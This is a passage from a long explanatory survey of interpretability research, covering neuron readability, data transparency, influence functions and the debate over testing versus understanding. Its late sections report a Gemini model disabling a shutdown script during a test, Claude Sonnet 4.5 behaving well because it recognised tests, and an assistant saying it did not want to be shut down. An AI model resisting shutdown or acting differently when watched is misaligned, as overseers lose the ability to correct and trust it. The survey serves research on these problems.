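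The figures from 2023 were far lower. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

Both the models and the tools changed between these figures, and nobody has measured how much each change contributed. The one-layer model was tiny, and the newer tools are better. One tool reported that a neuron for the Titanic also had unrelated functions, but it had used only the text before each firing. When Cammarata looked at what came next, he found that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

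The standard for calling a neuron readable also changed. The Titanic neuron fires strongly on the ship and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. An auditor who counts only strong firings will report one job, while one who also counts weak firings may report several related jobs. In small samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures at about 97 percent. He says the percentage depends on the activation threshold and on what the auditor accepts as "one thing". He would have preferred not to give a single score, but early readers wanted a rough number.

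Counting poles instead of neurons can also raise the share classed as clean. A neuron with one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated function when it is negative has two clean poles, though many people would call the neuron itself polysemantic. If 90 percent of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both are clean in only 81 percent of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 917,504 poles, an unexplained 2 to 4 percent would be about 18,000 to 37,000 poles. Those might be the ones an auditor needs to understand when looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour.

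### Whether the weak activations matter

An audit can reasonably ignore weak activations only if the model makes little use of them. Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that included Cammarata, tested this in November 2026 on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero.

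This raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. For a model with an average loss of 2, an increase of that size is 0.058 and would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6 percent, for example from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. So most of these activations contribute little to ordinary prediction. It is harder to tell from an average over ordinary text whether they contribute to something rare.

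The test behind the headline figure also left out each layer's shared expert, which runs on every token. inneratom-ai calculated that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent to stay within the same rise in loss. The model can still do without most activations on any one token, although larger models need more neurons.

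To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons used the result. They then grouped activations with similar causes and uses into what they call modes. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "Tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have more than one meaning.

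Research agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the team tested by using it to predict the neuron's behavior. The easiest result to overrate is the 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing passages that make a neuron fire from random text. A judge model given the description that a neuron responds to Colorado will rarely confuse a passage about Denver with a random one, but it would more often confuse it with a passage about Utah.

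In the more demanding simulation test, the researchers ablated a neuron and measured the damage to the model's predictions. A judge model then used only the written description to estimate how strongly the neuron would have fired on each token, and the researchers substituted these estimates for the missing activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could at best repair, which suggests that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons contribute. In a further test, a model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were only plausible labels.

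Some of the cleanness may come from the router. A neuron in an expert for computer code receives mostly code, so it has fewer chances to respond to anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them, and that an ordinary clustering method could sort the tokens almost as well. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

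### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Before Cammarata's essay appeared, Arora and colleagues at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce had found some of the strongest support for the view that neurons are already readable. They asked how many neurons a researcher needs to account for one behaviour, and whether fewer sparse autoencoder features would be enough. The main behaviour they studied was a model's choice between verb forms such as "have" and "has".

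To test a proposed circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured how far the model still preferred the correct verb. If m is the size of that preference, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m(circuit only) − m(everything averaged)) / (m(whole model) − m(everything averaged))

Suppose the whole model prefers "have" by 4 points, and the preference disappears when everything is averaged. A circuit that keeps 3.8 points has a faithfulness of 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging only the circuit. If the preference remains, the model has another way to do the task, so the circuit is incomplete.

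Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices of method. First, researchers had measured the output of the whole feed-forward step, where each of the 4,096 numbers mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Measuring the neurons' own activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, researchers had used a noisy method to estimate how much each unit mattered. With a better one, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly as good as the autoencoder features.

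Neurons also have the practical advantage of introducing no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts. A circuit made of autoencoder features needs an extra term for this error, which nobody can interpret.

These experiments measured how few neurons a task needs, and even a small circuit could in principle consist of unreadable neurons. Verb agreement is also a simple, regular task. But the result undermines a common reason for using autoencoders, namely the belief that computations involve too many neurons to follow.

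### Three old objections and the J-lens

Shone and Dunlap, who worked through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, addressed three reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. A neuron's output vector never changes, so its contribution should be easier to identify than the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" and use this idea to compare tuned models with their untuned versions.

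The vector w is still a list of thousands of numbers. To turn it into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens estimates which words a change in the residual stream would make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer i, the team computed the table

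J(i) = average of ∂r(final, t′) / ∂r(i, t)

Here r(i, t) is the residual stream after layer i at token t, and r(final, t′) is the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction describes how much a tiny change in the first would alter the second, and the average covers many pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. If the stream has 4,096 numbers, J(i) is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Multiplying a vector by J(i) and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

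Averaging separates a direction's general effects from those specific to one context. "Bridge" will rank high if a direction makes it more likely in almost every prompt, but an effect that appears in only one of the 1,000 prompts will mostly disappear in the average. When the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

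A researcher who applies the lens to a neuron has to account for the sign of its activation. The neuron that adds "John" in Llama 3.1 has only negative activations when its gate is open, so it always adds −w. Applying the lens to w itself would mean reading the opposite direction from the one the neuron adds.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This only partly answers the original objection, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different texts. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. Facts were spread out, and the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Deleting a fact is therefore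 still inconvenient, but reading how the model recalls it is much easier than it would be if the neurons were unrelated.

These findings are limited because the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to text positions that corrupt the average and built an improved version, the J++ lens, that mostly discards those positions. They describe the work as preliminary.

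### The critics

MIT Technology Review reported the main objections to Cammarata's essay soon after it appeared, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises them. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Goodfire's technical paper came out three weeks later, and "hunch" now describes only part of the view. Goodfire has measured how much the model loses without its weak activations and how well descriptions predict its strong ones, and groups outside the company have measured the size of circuits and the contributions of single neurons. The 90 percent figure and the near-perfect score for the retrained Inception v1 are also counts, but depend on someone's judgement of what makes a neuron readable. The claim that recursive generalization explains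 most of the remaining mixed neurons is still a hypothesis, and Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. The evidence partly supports him. In the Qwen3-32B audit, a neuron counts as readable if its strong firings have one main theme, but knowing that theme is much less than knowing how the model uses the neuron to decide what to tell a customer.

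Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be right, because Hilton's covers everything a model does internally, while Cammarata's covers only descriptions of individual neurons.

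Cammarata accepts part of this. He has said that some readers took his claims too far, that he is not offering a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. For example, in a layer that multiplies p by q through their sum and difference, each neuron has a short, accurate description, but p appears only in a combination of neurons.

As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the companies that make the most widely used assistants knows whether these methods work on those models, whose architectures are private. For open models, inneratom-ai plan their own labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

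## The view that secrecy and unread data cause much of the opacity

Some researchers attribute much of the opacity to factors outside the network, namely secrecy and training data that nobody has read. For example, an assistant's answer about a drug dose depends partly on the medical text in its training data. Someone who can't read that text is missing part of the explanation, even if they can interpret the model's neurons.

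### Thirty thousand years of reading

Olmo 3 is a good example because anyone can download the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain it, along with the pool of 9 trillion from which Ettinger and colleagues selected them. Llama 3's corpus would take one person 75,000 years to read without a break. At the same speed, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take one person about 30,000 years, or a thousand people reading eight hours a day 90 years. Other developers use more data. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes an open-weight model with a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens.

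The tuning data is far smaller. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for the whole Olmo 3 family, which the same thousand readers could finish in about eight months. That would be expensive, but a large company could do it.

Reading a sample of the training data can easily miss rare problems. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of the earlier OLMo 2 contains 3.2 billion documents. One person could read one in every million of them in about five working weeks. If a thousand of the documents contained the same false medical claim, that sample would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of them. Software can search, count and filter the whole corpus, but only for things that someone has thought to look for, so it can miss private data that a model might repeat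 or documents that an attacker has planted.

### What developers disclose

Most developers don't publish their training corpus. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models of spring 2025. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

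The results for six of the companies show where the gaps are. Each figure is the share of a category's indicators that the company satisfied.

| Company | How it acquired data | Size and content of data | Basic facts about the model | Rules on acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 75% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 75% | 60% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
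| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Companies were much more open about what customers may do with a model than about what went into it. About half described their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Seven listed the abilities they had tuned the model for. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests used to advertise the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score is recall.

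The drop from 58 to 40.7 overstates the change because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added companies that had never taken part. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 open models or groups of models on the same 24 indicators of disclosure about pretraining. Between successive releases, disclosure fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave the share of each, but the later reports give only broader descriptions or categories, such as "general knowledge" and "code" for Llama 3. Models with downloadable parameters but no released data averaged 5.2 points out of 24, compared with 16.1 for models whose developers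 also released training code and either the data or enough information to reproduce it.

The word "open" can mean different things. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Fully open models exist, but they come mostly from institutes, universities and public consortia.

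### What a customer sees through an API

Many businesses don't have a copy of the model they rely on. Their software sends text to the vendor's servers and receives an answer through an interface called an API. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models closed-weight because the vendor exposes only the API.

Suppose an insurer runs its customer service this way. It can see its own prompts and the answers, and test the assistant on thousands of past enquiries. It can also read the vendor's terms of use, change log and usually some benchmark results. It can't record activations, ablate a neuron or train a probe, so it can't use any of the methods in the previous two sections. It may not even know how many parameters the model has.

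If the assistant starts answering a question about flood cover differently, the insurer can confirm the change by rerunning its tests, but it can't easily find the cause. The vendor may have changed the model or its hidden instructions, or started serving a compressed version with its parameters rounded to fewer digits. Six of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored had not published a protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

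Downloading an open-weight model would solve some of this. The insurer could keep one version indefinitely and hire someone to inspect it. But without the training corpus, the insurer still couldn't check whether an outdated policy document in it had produced the wrong answer about flood cover.

### Why companies withhold

Developers have a legal motive to keep training data secret. Several face copyright suits, and Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Publishing a corpus can give future plaintiffs evidence that their works were used. It can also expose personal information that was previously hard to find.

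Developers also keep their data recipes secret because of competition. Selecting and mixing data takes expensive experiments, and a rival who reads the recipe gets the results without running them. Publishing the parameters gives rivals the finished model, and the developer can't take it back. Anyone with a copy can also train away the model's refusals. These are serious concerns, and a company that believes its model could help an attacker has good reason not to let everyone download it.

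But security doesn't justify every omission. Anthropic and Google both cite it as a reason for withholding some information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their parameters from theft to earn the indicator for that disclosure. It's also unclear whether numbering versions would help a thief. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the list, although IBM may have less to lose than a company competing for the most capable model.

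A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as other companies for transparency about data, computing power and other inputs. Companies can also give vetted auditors access that they deny the public, and auditing contests have begun to measure how much each level of access helps.

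### Matching an answer against the corpus

When the training corpus is available, the simplest way to trace an answer is to search the corpus for the same wording. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to do this for the OLMo models across 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining and tuning data.

To search the corpus quickly, OLMoTrace uses a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Looking up a phrase then works like looking up a word in a dictionary, and about 42 halvings narrow 4.6 trillion positions to one. The software does this from each position in the answer and finds the longest stretches that occur word for word in the corpus. It then discards most of them, preferring long stretches of uncommon words, because matches for common phrases such as "one of the most" are uninformative. For a typical answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 stretches. It retrieves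 up to ten documents for each and sorts them by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

In one example, an OLMo model solved a mathematics competition problem, and its answer included the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. OLMoTrace found that line verbatim in the tuning data. The match raises the possibility that the model recalled the line, which a reader might otherwise have taken for a new calculation. But a model that could do the calculation would write the same line, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

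Text matching also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name split a match in two, and for snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. A paraphrased medical claim would presumably cause the same problem.

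### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a given document had not been in the training data. The obvious way to measure that change is to remove the document and train again. Pretraining and midtraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, so testing ten documents one at a time would occupy the same cluster for more than a year.

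An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which for a training document z and an answer q is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) contains one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss on z would change if that parameter rose slightly. If the gradients for z and q point the same way, training on z made q more likely. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters move. Dividing by H gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise that average loss.

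In a model with two parameters, the gradients might be (2, 1) for the document and (1, 3) for the answer. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 2 + 3 = 5. If the rest of the data constrains the first parameter ten times as strongly as the second, so that H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the influence is 2/10 + 3/1 = 3.2. The positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less likely.

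For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they consider. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found shortcuts for both problems and applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they covered only the feed-forward layers and a fraction of the corpus.

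They found that influence was usually spread over many documents, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorising a handful of texts. In larger models, the similarities between the influential documents and the answer were also more abstract. When an assistant said it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential texts for a model with 810 million parameters merely shared phrases such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer asks its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Oddly, influence fell almost to zero when a document contained the key phrases in reverse order.

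The shutdown example is less conclusive than it looks. A tuned assistant produced the answer, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influences for the pretrained model, so their results leave out any effect of the tuning data.

Attribution methods have mixed results on factual questions. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues, studying models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, found documents supporting the relevant fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search finds such documents better than gradient-based methods in some comparisons and worse in others. A method that misses these documents hasn't necessarily failed, since a document can make an answer more likely without stating it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*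 (2026) reports that the gap between influential documents and documents that state the fact narrows as models grow.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether the scores pick out the right texts. They removed all the sentences that expressed a particular fact or grammatical pattern, trained a second model without them, and checked that it had failed to learn the fact or pattern. Then they checked whether influence functions gave high scores to the removed sentences. On average the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern, and the results varied with the method and model size. The largest training set was about a thousandth the size of Olmo 3's, so the test is weak evidence of how well the scores work on a commercial model.

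Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence can also fail to show where a model learned a fact. If ten thousand documents name the capital of France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each would have an influence near zero even though the model learned the fact from them as a group.

### Whether researchers test on the right texts

In November 2026 testingthewaters made a different argument about data, in response to Goodfire's claim that neurons are readable. The "datasets" in the essay's title are the prompts and documents on which researchers test their explanations, not the training corpus. To catch problems before they happen, interpretability needs explanations that predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and testingthewaters suggests asking whether we learn more from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

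The essay lists texts that would make a harder test:

- patterns invented for the occasion, which the model has to work out from the prompt alone
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens such as "solidgoldmagikarp", a username that made some older models behave bizarrely
- system prompts and statements of a model's intended character, which developers may emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

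Average scores can hide failures on rare texts. If one token in 100,000 comes from a jailbreak, a set of neuron descriptions could be wrong on all of those tokens and lose only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy.

The argument is a good reason to want better tests, but testingthewaters reports no results from such tests. Neuron descriptions might still be accurate on jailbreaks. Secrecy makes this harder to check, because a researcher without the training corpus can't be sure which prompts are new to the model.

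### What full access leaves unexplained

Companies don't understand their own models, so secrecy can't be the main cause of opacity. Anthropic's researchers had full access to Claude 3 Sonnet, yet even their largest dictionary of its features was far from complete.

Olmo 3 puts outsiders in nearly the same position, because its data, parameters, code and intermediate versions are all public. A year after its release, nobody can explain in general how it arrives at its answers. Knowing the training text doesn't reveal what rule a network learned from it. In one experiment that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, researchers removed every phrase of the form "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and the model still learned the construction from related ones.

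Access to training data settles some questions that outsiders could otherwise only argue about. Researchers using reinforcement learning on open-weight models have found that meaningless rewards can raise benchmark scores as much as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues suggest this may happen because the models' undisclosed midtraining data already contained the benchmark questions. Olmo 3's training data is public, so anyone can search it for those questions.

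Saved versions from different points in training are useful too. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed at the same time. These are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Researchers could not have seen this change by studying only the finished model. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, announced five more small, fully open models with intermediate versions for this kind of research.

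## Whether a model must be understood before it is relied on

Companies already use large language models to deal with customers, write software and summarise medical records, although nobody can fully explain how the models work. Researchers disagree about how risky that is. Some argue that a developer who can't explain a model's behaviour can't rule out that it will do something terrible. Others believe that testing, monitoring and a few tools that partly explain a model are enough, or at least the best anyone will get. A few would keep opaque models out of serious decisions and use models that people can understand instead.

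### What testing cannot rule out

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells large language models, made the best-known argument for understanding them in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argued that many of the risks of AI are consequences of opacity. For example, developers can filter out the jailbreaks they know about, but they discover a new one only when somebody tries it. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Amodei made a similar point about deception. A deceptive model would give reassuring answers to questions about its honesty, so a model's answers are poor evidence of whether it is honest.

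Simple arithmetic supports the worry. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 test conversations without a failure. More generally, n clean tests (tests without a failure) rule out only failure rates above roughly 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A company that handles a million conversations a day and wants fewer than ten dangerous answers a day would need about 300,000 clean tests. Those tests would also have to resemble what users type, which is hard to ensure because attackers deliberately write prompts unlike the tests.

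Paul Christiano, who returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director in 2026, believes that the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend, stems from the incomprehensibility of those systems. In *Returning to ARC*, he points out that anyone can test how many random maths problems GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can calculate that number from how the model works. Since researchers don't know why a model succeeds, they don't know which changes in its inputs would make it fail.

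### How far away full understanding is

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, compares testing to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each message reveals little, and a programmer can easily draw the wrong conclusion. With a debugger, the programmer can inspect the program's internal state and often discovers several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also argues, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, that a safety method nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change. He accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify trying.

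By ARC's unusually exact definition, researchers understand a model only if they can deduce from its parameters how well it performs, without generalising from examples. ARC tried this on *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. One network has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers. The researchers worked out that it should be wrong about once in 13,000 attempts, very close to the measured rate. The largest network they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into another with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy, and have learned what several of its 16 neurons do. But they can't turn this into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 19 million times as many parameters.

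ARC would accept an explanation of a large model that is as long as the model and just as incomprehensible, provided that an algorithm could use it to estimate how often the model fails. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the benefit with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find that out, but three million are enough to measure the conditions separately.

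Someone has to know how the model works to tell whether the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of all three would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, but measuring each condition separately would give the same results.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before that point. So even he thinks developers can probably do without full understanding in principle, although he worries they won't use existing methods well enough.

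Amodei's aim is more modest than ARC's. He wants a check-up for models, something like an MRI scan, that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. In 2025 he announced that Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" this way by 2027. Anthropic looks unlikely to meet that deadline now that its interpretability team has shifted to more immediate safety work.

### The case for partial tools

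Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks reverse engineering was the wrong goal from the start. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare a language model to the weather. Meteorologists forecast rain from large-scale patterns instead of following each molecule, because a system with so many interacting parts is easier to predict that way. A model's parameters can also take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph, or a kilobyte. Such a billionfold compression would first lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

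This is a strong argument against explanations meant for people to read. It doesn't apply to ARC's explanations, which can be as large as the model, but ARC has not yet shown that it can find them for any but the tiniest networks.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a decade of disappointments. One technique for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a network gave almost the same picture after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". That verdict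 is too harsh now that researchers have traced verb agreement to small circuits, but nobody has shown that tracing such circuits makes a deployed model safer.

They don't recommend relying on testing alone. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and then strengthen or weaken them. A developer can do this without knowing how the model computes the pattern.

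Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in May 2025. He agrees with advocates of interpretability that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could pass any behavioural test, but argues that they forget inspection has equally deep problems. One problem is that researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model to be sure. One reader suggested running only the part that researchers understand. Nanda replied that this part might still contain things nobody had noticed, and that he mainly doubted whether anyone could get that far.

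Nanda therefore recommends using several imperfect methods together. Suppose testing misses one dangerous model in ten and inspection misses three in ten. If the misses are unrelated, three in a hundred will get past both. If inspection misses every model that testing misses, it adds nothing. On this view, inspection is worth having even when it is less accurate than testing, as long as it catches some dangerous models that testing misses.

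By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) advises researchers to choose a concrete problem and try the simplest method first. His team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a test, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its neurons, and found that it couldn't both finish its maths tasks and comply with the shutdown, and had no clear instruction about which came first. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

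### The comparison with medicines

People who think testing is enough often point to medicine, as the philosopher Alex John London did in a 2019 essay on AI in hospitals. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before John Vane's work in 1971 explained how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. They use both because trials and long experience show that the drugs work. On this argument, a hospital should ask for the same evidence about a diagnostic model and not require an explanation that it doesn't require for drugs.

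The comparison with aspirin works well for a fixed model with a narrow job. If a hospital tests a model that reads chest scans on thousands of scans from similar patients, the results are good evidence about how it will do on the next patient. The comparison works less well for a general assistant. Unlike aspirin, the assistant may change several times a year as the vendor replaces its model, and some users try to make it fail.

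Unlike a drug, a model can also behave better because it is being tested. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

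This is the best piece of evidence in the dispute, and it supports both sides. Testing alone had given a false result, as Amodei would have predicted. But the researchers corrected it, at least in part, with simple steering, while understanding very little of the rest of the model. Such corrections may become harder. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing in September that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques.

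Medicine also has cases where knowing the mechanism would have helped. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Some pharmacologists had suspected this about five years earlier, because the drug reduces the body's production of a substance that helps prevent clots. They understood only part of what the drug did, but enough to say what the trials should look for.

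### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand, instead of opaque models that are simply trusted or explained afterwards. An explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the model itself. If an explanation describes the model correctly in 90 percent of cases, someone who relies on it will be misled in the other 10 percent and won't know which ones.

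Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can use more than a hundred pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues produced a simple model that predicts a new arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences at any age. On data from Florida it was about as accurate as COMPAS. With this model, a defendant can check whether the court has the right age and record, and can argue that the rule is unfair.

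Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. Nobody has come close to building a system that can hold a conversation from a short list of rules, so anyone who wants an interpretable language model has to change how the network learns.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

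One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit counts the brackets in nested lists. It tracks depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is what Gao means by the value of a debugger, although each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and real models perform far more tasks.

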